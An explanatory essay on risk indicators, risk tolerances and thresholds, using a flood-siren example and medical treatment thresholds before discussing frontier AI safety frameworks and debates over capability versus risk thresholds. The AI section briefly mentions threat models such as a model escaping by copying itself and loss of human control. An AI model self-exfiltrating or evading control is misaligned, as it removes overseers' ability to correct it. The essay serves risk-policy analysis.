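# Measured risk indicators and stated risk tolerance in risk management and AI safety policy

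## What risk indicators and risk tolerances are

A risk indicator is something people measure to judge how dangerous a situation is. A risk tolerance is a decision about how much danger to accept. Both ideas come from risk management, the practice of finding, assessing and limiting what could go wrong in an organisation. Writers on AI policy have borrowed them for deciding when an AI model is safe enough to train or release.

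Suppose a dike keeps the lower streets of a town dry until the river gauge reads 6 metres. The council also owns flood boards that a crew can fix along the top of the dike, which raise that limit to 7 metres. Fixing them takes hours, so the council has to pick a gauge reading at which a siren calls the crew out. The council's engineer estimates from old records that the river passes 6 metres in 5% of years and 7 metres in 0.4% of years. In the other 4.6% of years, the river peaks between 6 and 7 metres, and the boards keep the streets dry if the crew fixes them in time.

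The later the siren, the likelier the crew is to be late. If *q* is the chance of that, the yearly chance of a flood is 0.4% + 4.6% × *q*. The engineer works it out for three possible siren levels:

| Siren sounds at | Chance the crew is late | Yearly chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 metres | 40% | 2.24% |
| 5.0 metres | 10% | 0.86% |
| 4.5 metres | 2% | 0.49% |

The engineer can pick a row only after someone decides how often the town will accept a flood. If the council accepts a 1% chance a year, the siren should go off at 5.0 metres, because 5.5 is too risky and 4.5 would call out the crew more often than that limit requires. On the same river with the same gauge, a council that accepted only 0.5% would have to choose 4.5 metres. No siren level could meet a limit of 0.3%, because floods above 7 metres already account for a 0.4% chance a year. The town would then need a higher dike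 or fewer houses behind it.

The right level for the siren depends as much on the engineer's account of the river as on the council's choice. Suppose a new embankment upstream makes the water rise faster, so that the crew is now too late a quarter of the time when the siren sounds at 5.0 metres. The yearly chance of a flood rises to 1.55%, and the siren has to sound at a lower level even though the amount of flooding considered acceptable hasn't changed.

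### The basic terms

*Risk* is the probability of a harm over a stated period, together with its severity. Without the boards, the town faces a 5% risk each year of water in the lower streets. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. With the boards and a siren at 5.0 metres, it is 0.86%.

The gauge reading is a *key risk indicator* (KRI), a measurable proxy for the level of risk. The 5.0-metre mark is a *KRI threshold*, the indicator value at which a stated action must be taken. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well the safeguards work. The council could hold drills and use the share the crew finishes in time as its KCI. With the siren at 5.0 metres, the yearly risk stays under 1% as long as the crew finishes in time in at least 87% of floods, so the council should want at least that success rate in drills.

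The council's 1% a year is a *risk tolerance*, the most risk someone has decided to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. The severity is necessary because a council that accepts a 1% chance of wet cellars may well want a far lower figure for a dike collapse that drowns people. *Risk appetite* is a broader and usually vaguer term for the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take on in pursuit of its aims. For example, the council lets people build houses on the flood plain because the town needs the room, but it keeps the hospital on the hill.

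A *risk model* connects the gauge to the tolerance. It is a step-by-step account of how harm could come about, with estimates that turn indicator values into probabilities of harm. The town's model has only a few steps (the river rises, the siren sounds, the crew finishes or doesn't, the water comes over or doesn't), and each has a numerical estimate.

All of this also applies to AI, though "model" now has two meanings. The risk indicator is a test result for an AI model, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A control indicator might be the share of harmful requests that the developer's filters block. A tolerance might be a 1% chance per year of a given disaster. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use the terms in these senses in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* and explicitly distinguish a tolerance from a KRI threshold.

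### What the standards mean by them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, maintains a vocabulary of risk management, ISO 31073, which replaced Guide 73. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces ISO 31073 without changes. ISO defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Its term "level of risk" is closer to what most people call the size of a risk.

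| Term | ISO 31073 | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | The magnitude of a risk, in terms of "the combination of consequences and their likelihood" | A 0.86% chance a year of water in the lower streets |
| Risk criteria | "terms of reference against which the significance of risk is evaluated" | The 1% limit, and the rule for what counts as a flood |
| Risk appetite | "amount and type of risk that an organization is willing to pursue or retain" | Houses on the flood plain, but no hospital |
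| Risk tolerance | An organisation's or interested party's "readiness to bear the residual risk in order to achieve its objectives" | Willingness to live with the floods that the boards will not stop |
| Residual risk | "risk remaining after risk treatment" | The 0.86% |

ISO defines risk tolerance as a readiness to bear risk, without specifying a number. A stated maximum such as 1% a year arguably fits ISO's definition of risk criteria better than its definition of risk tolerance, which is one reason people who agree on the substance can still misunderstand each other.

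Only an organisation has a risk appetite, but an interested party can also have a risk tolerance. An interested party is anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are. People in the lower streets may therefore have their own tolerance, which may be lower than the council's. The vocabulary has no entry for "indicator" or "threshold".

The process in which these terms do their work is in a companion document, ISO 31000, or ISO's *Risk management* (2018). It is a set of guidelines for organisations of any kind, and it contains no figure for acceptable risk. The words "appetite" and "tolerance" do not occur in it either. ISO writes instead of the "amount and type of risk" that an organisation may or may not take, and asks the organisation to proceed roughly as follows:

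1. Specify that amount and type of risk, and define criteria for judging how much a risk matters (clause 6.3.4). This includes settling how to measure likelihood and consequences, over what time, and how to count several risks together.
2. Identify the risks (6.4.2). "Indicators of emerging risks" appear here, in a list of things to consider.
3. Analyse them (6.4.3), looking at likelihood, consequences and how well existing controls work, and where appropriate arrive at a level of risk.
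4. Compare the results of the analysis with the criteria (6.4.4). The organisation may then do nothing further, consider treating the risk, study it more, keep its present controls or reconsider its objectives.
5. Treat the risk if necessary, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treat it further if it is not (6.5.1).

Step 4 compares the analysed risk with the criteria, in this case the engineer's 0.86% with the council's 1%. A gauge reading enters the process earlier, as evidence. The analysis must first turn it into a level of risk, which step 4 can then compare with the criteria.

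ISO wants the criteria in place at the beginning of the assessment, but it also calls them dynamic and tells organisations to review them continually and amend them if necessary. Revising them is sensible if a town's population doubles, but a council could also raise its limit from 1% to 2.5% after finding that its crew is slow. The guidelines contain no test for telling a considered revision from a convenient one. ISO does ask organisations to take account of their obligations and stakeholders' views when they set the criteria, so the council should at least hear from the people in the lower streets. The wording may change, since a third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is at the committee-draft stage.

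The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide for AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In the chapter *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST treats risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It adapts its definition of risk tolerance from Guide 73, describing how far an organisation, or anyone else with a role in an AI system, has the "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". Guide 73 specified the risk after treatment, but NIST's version omits that qualification. Read literally, it does not specify whether a developer should compare its tolerance with the risk from the model alone or with the risk once safeguards are on. In the town example, the risk was 5% before treatment and 0.86% after.

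NIST says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It expects tolerances to differ between organisations and uses, and to change as systems and norms do. Where no established guidelines exist, it says an organisation should define a reasonable tolerance and then use the framework to manage risks within it. NIST comes closest to setting a limit in a passage on unacceptable risk, which says that if a system is already causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, those responsible should safely stop developing and using it until they have the danger under control. NIST attaches no probability to "catastrophic risks are present", so two developers could both claim to follow this advice while accepting very different odds. NIST is now revising the framework under a White House instruction about references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

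Everyday business usage is looser than that in any of these texts. In *ERM and Risk Appetite*, an article for corporate risk managers, Boultwood and Duncan (2025) define tolerance as the specific maximum risk that an organisation is willing to take. Their example, with invented numbers, is a dashboard of staff attrition with a floor at 2% and a ceiling at 5%. They describe a rate between these lines as within the board's risk tolerance, so the tolerance is a band on the indicator itself. This probably causes little trouble, because people leaving is a large part of the harm that the company worries about. But if a council applied the same usage to the river and announced a tolerance of 5.0 metres, residents could not work out from that how often to expect flooding in their homes.

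### Three uses of "threshold"

The word "threshold" causes further confusion in AI policy because it can refer to the computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, or the level of risk it creates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes the three.

A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The main advantage of using training compute is that a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model will be, so it is useful mainly for deciding when to start measuring the danger more directly.

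A *capability threshold* is a key risk indicator (KRI) threshold defined by something an AI model can do, such as give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer promises to add further safeguards when a model reaches it. Capabilities are a better proxy for risk than compute is, and they are easier to assess than risk itself.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. "Risk threshold" in this sense is another name for a risk tolerance, which the other two kinds of threshold do not state.

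Whether a model goes ahead nevertheless often depends on capability thresholds. A *risk acceptance criterion* is a policy's test for whether a risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count both capability thresholds and risk thresholds as such criteria, but treat compute thresholds only as a first filter. That description seems right, since a crew with orders to stay at home until the gauge reads 5.0 metres is following an acceptance criterion. But the order would be the same for any tolerance from 0.86% up to just under 2.24%, or if the council had never discussed a tolerance and had simply picked a round number. Finding out which was the case would require seeing the engineer's table and the minutes of the council meeting.

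### Frontier safety frameworks

Most of the thresholds in dispute appear in *frontier safety frameworks*, which are developers' published policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or the loss of human control over an AI system. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers write them partly because sixteen companies undertook at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also write them because much of the danger may come from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, and commercial pressure to compromise on safety grows as a release date approaches. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that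 the acceptance criterion in these policies is most often a capability threshold, whereas established standards typically base theirs on an explicit method for determining tolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses one developer's policy that uses a capability threshold in place of a tolerance, which the assessment calls a "pseudo risk tolerance", and uses tests as its indicators. The developer names two biology benchmarks for its preliminary checks, LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio, but doesn't specify what score on either would be cause for concern.

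## Why a measurement cannot say how much risk to accept

If the developer did publish the score on each of its two benchmarks at which it planned to act, readers would still not know how much risk it had accepted. A measurement changes the estimated probability of a harm. The probability at which someone should act depends instead on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome it would be to prevent. Setting a cut-off on the measurement requires both probabilities. The clearest account of this comes from medicine, because doctors have to decide whom to treat using tests that are sometimes wrong.

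### The treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out in 1975 how probable an illness must be before a doctor should treat it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they extended the method to deciding whether to run a test. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate the derivation using utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is.

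Suppose a doctor can learn nothing more about a patient and has to choose between treating and not treating. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill. *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient, meaning how much better off she is than if the doctor had left her alone. *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one, through side effects for example. Treatment then has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*, so the doctor should treat when

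*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p* × (*H* + *B*) > *H*, so the doctor should treat when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, and it contains no test result. It depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so the doctor doesn't need to put an absolute value on health. If she would accept up to nine needless treatments to treat one sick person, *B* is nine times *H* and the threshold is 10%.

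*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer from the US Institute of Medicine, describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the contrast agent needed for the definitive scan. Many physicians say they would start a blood thinner even if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. By the formula, those physicians think the benefit of treating a real clot is 9 to 19 times the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have one.

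### One test result and two decisions

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning it comes back positive for 90% of the people who have the illness and negative for 90% of the people who don't. If a patient tests positive, how likely is she to be ill?

A woman's chance of being ill after a positive test depends on how common the illness is among the people who take the test. If 1% of them are ill, the test catches 9 of the 10 sick people in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of the 108 positive results are correct, so her chance of being ill is 8.3%. If 10% are ill, the test flags 90 sick people and 90 healthy ones in every 1,000, and her chance is 50%.

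With *H* = 1 and *B* = 9, the threshold is 10%, so the doctor should treat the patient from the group where the illness is common but not the other, even though their test results are identical. Here the facts differ and the doctor's values stay the same, whereas in the table *H* and *B* change and each patient's chance of illness is fixed.

| Harm of treating a healthy patient (*H*) | Benefit of treating a sick one (*B*) | Threshold | Patient with an 8.3% chance | Patient with a 50% chance |
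|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | Don't treat | Treat |
| 1 | 19 | 5% | Treat | Treat |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | Don't treat | Don't treat |

Many tests give a score on a continuous scale, and someone has to decide which scores count as positive. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) point out that a doctor can move this cut-off to trade sensitivity against specificity, depending on her goals. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what she needs to know in order to choose it. The odds of illness after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the result's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that result occurs in sick people than in healthy ones. Expressed as odds, the treatment threshold is *H* to *B*. The doctor should therefore treat when

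(odds before the test) × (likelihood ratio of the score) > *H* / *B*.

Everything on the left side is a matter of fact, and her preferences enter on the right. If higher scores are more typical of illness, the cut-off is the score at which the two sides are equal. When 1% of patients are ill and *B* is nine times *H*, a score justifies treatment only if it is more than 11 times as common in the sick as in the healthy. A positive result on the example test is only 9 times as common, so it does not justify treatment. If 10% are ill instead, any score more common in the sick than in the healthy justifies treatment.

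Preferences also affect whether measuring is worthwhile. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper derives two thresholds for the probability of illness. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing. For the example test, these would be 1.2% and 50% if the test itself did no harm. In the group where 1% are ill, even a positive result wouldn't change the doctor's decision, so she has no reason to run the test. A doctor who thinks *B* is 19 times *H* should test between 0.6% and 32%.

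### Separating the facts from the weights

*H* and *B* depend on what the treatment does as well as on preferences. Djulbegovic and colleagues separate the treatment's effects from preferences for patients who have already had a blood clot and finished several months of treatment. In a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, 7.1% of patients on a placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug had another clot, a reduction of 81.2%. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%.

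Let *M* be a patient's chance of another clot without the drug, and *w* how bad she thinks a bleed is compared with a clot. The drug lowers her chance of a clot by 0.812 × *M* and raises her chance of a bleed by 0.048, so she should take it when *M* is greater than *w* × 0.048 / 0.812. If she thinks the two are equally bad, the threshold is 5.9%. Most patients regard a bleed as about three quarters as bad as a clot, which gives 4.4%. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3%.

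The trial data are the same in all three cases. A patient with a 3% chance of another clot should take the drug if she thinks a bleed is less than about half as bad as a clot, but she cannot get that judgment from trial data.

The treatment threshold relies on simplifying assumptions. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list them in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, including a single possible illness and a well-defined, effective treatment. They add that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find it hard to put numbers on how much they value an outcome. Doctors often act at probabilities well away from those the formula recommends. Replacing the formula would not remove the need for a value judgement. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for cases where nobody can say how probable each hypothesis was to begin with. Under this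 rule, people choose the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss. They don't need prior probabilities, but they still have to say how bad each mistake would be.

### Four errors

People who treat a cut-off as if it were itself the acceptable level of risk are liable to make at least four mistakes.

A risk threshold copied from the data a model scores doesn't show how much risk to accept. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. In the data used, 41% of the women had cancer, and a doctor might decide to call everyone with an estimated risk above 41% high-risk. But that figure only describes which women came to the clinics. Wynants and colleagues estimate that death or severe illness follows 95% of missed cancers,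 15% of treated ones and 5% of needless operations. So the benefit of treating a cancer (*B*) is 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, the harm of a needless operation (*H*) is 5, and the threshold is *H*/(*B* + *H*) = 5/85, or about 6%.

Their accuracy figures imply that, for every 1,000 women like these, a cut-off of 41% instead of 6% would spare about 160 women a needless intervention but miss about 60 more cancers. To defend the 41% cut-off, a doctor would have to believe that catching a cancer is worth only 1.4 needless interventions, whereas the estimates of harm suggest 16. Any cut-off on a probability implies a ratio like this, whether or not anyone chose it. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* calculates the ratio for a suggested rule that doctors should consider cholesterol-lowering statins once a patient's risk of heart disease reaches 7.5%. The rule makes sense if missing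 someone who will fall ill is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who won't.

Copying the cut-off is even less informative when it is just above the system's current score. An AI developer that set a benchmark limit this way would guarantee that its current model passed, whatever harm the model could do.

People can also keep using a cut-off after the link between score and harm has changed. Suppose a hospital treats everyone who tests positive on the example test, and 10% of its patients are ill. With *H* = 1 and *B* = 9, each 1,000 patients gain 90 × 9 = 810 units of benefit and suffer 90 units of harm. The health service then extends the rule to the general public, of whom 1% are ill. Each 1,000 people now gain 81 units and suffer 99, so the rule does more harm than good, although the test, the treatment and everyone's values are the same. The test's accuracy can change too. The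 Institute of Medicine primer warns that a test may be less sensitive to early disease than to advanced disease, and Wynants and colleagues warn that estimates of costs and benefits may not carry over to other times and places.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) used a thermometer to make a similar point about betting odds as a measure of belief. He noted that a column of mercury is a reliable sign of temperature only within a certain range, and that people use alcohol or gas thermometers outside it. A risk cut-off likewise stands in for a level of risk, and people who remember this have a reason to keep checking that it still does. If they think the cut-off is itself the acceptable level, they may resist moving it because that would look like a change in standards.

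A third mistake is to limit the risk of each item and ignore the total. This is easy to do because a test usually examines one item at a time, while people often care about all the harm over a year. Suppose a regulator lets a factory sell any batch of a drug that has at most a 0.1% chance of being poisonous, and the factory sells 500 batches a year, each at the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one batch is poisonous is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To keep that chance below 1%, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 0.002% per batch or restrict the number of batches. If the risks share a cause, such as one contaminated vat, a year with any poisonous batches is less likely, but many batches are poisonous when it happens.

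This is a good reason to settle in advance, as ISO asks, how to count several risks together. The problem affects the treatment threshold less than it affects a limit stated only in terms of harm, because each new patient brings an expected benefit to weigh against the expected harm.

Finally, people can argue about values as if they were arguing about data. Imagine two doctors who agree that a patient has an 8.3% chance of being ill. One would treat if the chance were at least 5%, and the other if it were at least 10%. If each states only a cut-off on the test score, they will seem to disagree about the test, and they may ask for another study of its accuracy. Even a perfect study would not settle their disagreement. It would be quicker to ask whether they would still disagree about treatment if they agreed on the patient's chance of being ill.

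When published risk thresholds differ, the reason is often unclear. Wynants and colleagues report that in 2013 two American heart associations lowered the level of risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for heart disease, and that a US government task force later raised it. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone whether the two sides expected different effects from treatment or valued the same effects differently.

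### Whether scientists can just report the probability

All of this assumes that someone can supply the probability and leave the value judgement to somebody else, which the philosopher Richard Rudner thought was impossible. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he started from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

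Rudner saw the same judgement in ordinary statistics, where researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of one kind of error, though there is no rigid theoretical reason for that figure. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

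Rudner argued that scientists would still make value judgements if they only reported how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. He reasoned that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement.

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician deciding whether to give it to a child needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. If a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe once for both, she will serve at least one of them badly. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict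 for everyone with less at stake. She can instead give both the same probability, or make a separate decision for each use.

Jeffrey replied to Rudner's argument about *p* that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. He acknowledged that his own view requires a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and doesn't look much like science as we know it (textbooks print Maxwell's equations without probabilities attached). He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his view, but denied that they could save Rudner's.

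Jeffrey seems to be right about the final decision, since the same probability can properly lead a physician and a vet to do different things. Rudner's point has more force for producing the estimate. If the evidence shows only that between 1% and 2% of the people tested are ill, the chance of illness after a positive result on the example test is between 8.3% and 15.5%. A treatment threshold of 10% lies inside that range, so a scientist who has to give the doctor a single figure could determine whether the patient is treated by choosing one figure over another. She can avoid some of this by reporting the whole range, although she still has to decide how wide to make it.

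Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her case rests partly on how advisers have to communicate their results and partly on the difference between private and public decisions. The disagreement is about who makes the value judgement, and neither Rudner nor Jeffrey thought that the data could determine it.

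### Choosing between options

A more radical objection is that the council in the dike example should never have looked for an acceptable level of risk. In *Acceptable risk*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1981) argue that people choose among options, each with its own benefits, costs and risks. Someone who chooses an option puts up with its risk, but that level of risk is not acceptable in itself, because the same person might refuse it if a better option were available. In a later article, also titled *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) applies this argument to the idea that some risks are too small to matter, and argues that nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits.

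The treatment threshold supports the objection. With *H* = 1 and *B* = 9, the threshold is 10%, so the doctor does not treat a patient with an 8.3% chance of illness. If a company then introduces a drug that does half as much harm to healthy patients and the same good to sick ones, the threshold falls to 0.5/9.5, or 5.3%, and the doctor should treat her. The patient is no more afraid of the illness than before, but an 8.3% chance of leaving it untreated is no longer worth accepting.

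The town is in much the same position, because no siren level can get its yearly chance of a flood below 0.4%. Most residents would probably accept that risk if a higher dike would bankrupt the town and nobody wants to move, but they would be foolish to accept it if a slightly higher dike turned out to be cheap. A fixed limit of 1% can also make the council complacent. It could stop at a siren level of 5.0 metres, where the risk is 0.86%, even if residents would gladly accept a few more call-outs to reduce the risk to 0.49%.

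So I don't think a tolerance can be a universal constant that applies whatever the alternatives are.

But the objection doesn't support using a measurement in place of a tolerance, because comparing options requires even more information beyond a test score.

A fixed tolerance is still useful, partly because it speeds up decisions. When there is time to talk, Wynants and colleagues prefer to give patients an exact estimate of their risk so that patients can set their own thresholds. In emergency medicine, where there often isn't time, they think fixed risk groups with a recommended action for each make decisions easier. A tolerance also lets people divide up the work. The engineer can choose a siren level without asking the council to weigh wet cellars against tired crews every time the river rises.

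A limit agreed in advance can also protect people from decisions that others make in their own interest. Someone who wants to go ahead can usually find a reason to think the benefits are unusually large this time, and the limit makes that harder to do unnoticed. This matters most when the benefits and the harm fall on different people. A builder who sells houses on a flood plain makes money from them, while the buyers suffer the flooding. Fischhoff argues in his 1994 article that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. Agreeing on a limit beforehand gives those people a chance to be heard.

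The treatment formula also shows roughly how much harm results when a fixed line is slightly wrong. The net benefit of treating a patient is *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*, which equals (*H* + *B*) × (*p* − threshold). With *H* = 1 and *B* = 9, the threshold is 10%, so mistakenly treating the patient with an 8.3% chance reduces net benefit by 10 × 0.017, or about a sixth of the harm of one needless treatment. Small errors in the line therefore do little damage in cases close to it. A single line works much worse when people's values differ as widely as those of the rivaroxaban patients, whose thresholds ran from 0.3% to 5.9%.

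A council that adopts a fixed tolerance should still reconsider it when its options change. If the embankment upstream meant the council could stay under 1% only by calling the crew out every week, its options would be worse than when it chose that limit. It could then fairly ask the people in the lower streets whether they would still choose the same limit.

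## How a risk tolerance can be turned into test thresholds for an AI model

The town could turn its limit into a siren level because its engineer had worked out the yearly chance of a flood for each gauge reading. AI developers started with the equivalent of the siren level. In 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a document in which a developer describes capabilities that would make its models too dangerous for its present safeguards, and promises to stop scaling the models up until the safeguards improve. Much of the debate since then has been about whether a developer also needs to set a limit on risk and estimate the risk at each level of capability.

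### What "unlikely" means

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (2023) objected that responsible scaling policies describe symptoms of risk without attaching a likelihood to the harm. One of his examples was the statement in Anthropic's policy that a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, would not escape by copying itself, partly because it was "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world". Campos pointed out that it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If ten models each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 1%, but at 1 in 10 it would be 65%. If a model did escape, nobody could tell whether the company had misjudged the risk or been unlucky.

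The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted these policies, had suggested that it would be a danger sign if a model let most people with a life-sciences degree do about as well at developing a biological weapon as specialists with PhDs do without AI. Campos asked whether it would be fine if a model helped only 10% of those people that much. He said it might be, but nobody can tell without a criterion such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

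Campos also asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. The poll was informal, so it is weak evidence about the danger, but it suggests that people could read the policy as permitting a risk that hardly anyone would knowingly accept. Campos wanted an independent body to pick a panel of forecasters and risk experts, who would estimate the chances of theft and catastrophic misuse and publish their results.

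The best-known reply in the comments came the next day from Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub. On his forum profile, he lists Anthropic as his employer and adds that he speaks only for himself. He had disclosed in an earlier post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, that he helped draft Anthropic's policy, so he had a stake in the dispute.

Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but didn't think that was the source of the disagreement. He thought that putting them into law would make it easier to get better laws later, because AI's growing economic impact would keep giving governments new occasions to act. In his earlier post he argued that voluntary commitments have often led to regulation, since governments know what to do when most companies have accepted a safety standard and a few are going ahead without it. Companies also find it easier to accept limits on future models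 than on products that already make them money. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also expected the policies to help bring about regulation, though he did not think voluntary action would be enough.

This reply is about politics and does not answer Campos's point about measurement. Campos also had a political worry, that companies would lobby for a weak version and policymakers would struggle to tell it from a strong one because neither contained numbers. A government that copied a capability threshold into law would also adopt whatever level of risk came with it.

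Hubinger argued that it may not matter much which capabilities a developer tests, because he expected most dangerous capabilities to be highly correlated. He thought researchers could check whether they are. If he is right, many different tests would serve as a warning, but a developer would still have to decide what level of danger should trigger it.

### Using a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold

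Koessler and colleagues propose a way to get some of the benefits of a risk threshold without relying too heavily on risk estimates. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because a risk threshold directly specifies how much harm is too much. The same skill at finding software flaws can be more or less dangerous depending on who can use the model and how quickly defenders repair their systems. Unlike a limit on the skill, a limit on expected harm accounts for those differences. It also lets a developer check whether it is equally strict about hacking and biology, which is hard to do by comparing scores on two unrelated tests.

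The drawback is that risk is much harder to evaluate than capability. A developer can run a set of hacking tasks as often as it likes, but it can't use repeated trials to measure the chance of a disaster next year.

Koessler and colleagues therefore distinguish direct from indirect use. A developer uses a risk threshold directly when it estimates a model's risk and compares the estimate with the threshold to decide whether to go ahead. To use it indirectly, the developer works out beforehand which capabilities, with which safeguards, would push the risk over the threshold, and then bases its decisions on tests for those capabilities. In the town, direct use would mean asking the engineer for a new flood estimate every time the river rose, and indirect use would mean setting the siren at 5.0 metres.

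Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk estimates should inform those decisions but not determine them. If the estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could be used more directly in decisions. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

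An advantage of the indirect method is that people can have the difficult argument about risk months before a release, when there is time to consult others and less money depends on the answer. The disadvantage is that the capability threshold can go out of date, as the siren level did when the new embankment made the river rise faster, so somebody has to keep redoing the calculation behind the threshold.

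The proposal does not specify numbers. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* and wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

Campos returned to the problem with colleagues in 2025 and proposed a full procedure that starts with the risk tolerance and derives everything else from it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses their scheme to grade companies' policies.

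Campos and colleagues prefer to state a risk tolerance with numbers for both the probability and the severity of harm. If severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe the harm in words and quantify only the probability. In their example, the yearly chance that a large language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure must not exceed 10%.

Risk tolerance is sometimes described as probability multiplied by severity, though the examples given with that description don't quite match it. A 1% chance of losing $500 million and a certain loss of $5 million have the same product, but people may well accept one and refuse the other. A limit on the probability of a loss of at least a stated size distinguishes between them.

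Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as they do for aircraft. Without such rules, they ask developers to set and document their own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

The developer then models the risk by writing out how a capability could lead to harm, in steps small enough to estimate. Engineers have two standard ways of doing this. An event tree starts from something going wrong and follows what could happen next, while a fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its possible causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

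Campos and colleagues propose filling many of the gaps with structured expert surveys. In a Delphi survey, for example, experts give separate estimates, see how their colleagues answered and then revise. They might estimate which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's odds of getting malware into a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, by 10 percentage points. Scores on a benchmark built from such tasks would be linked to real-world risk from the start, whereas most benchmarks are linked to it only later, if at all.

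The developer uses the risk model to set a threshold for a key risk indicator (KRI) and pairs it with a threshold for a key control indicator (KCI). If an AI model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach the KCI threshold. The most important KRIs are capabilities, but Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more.

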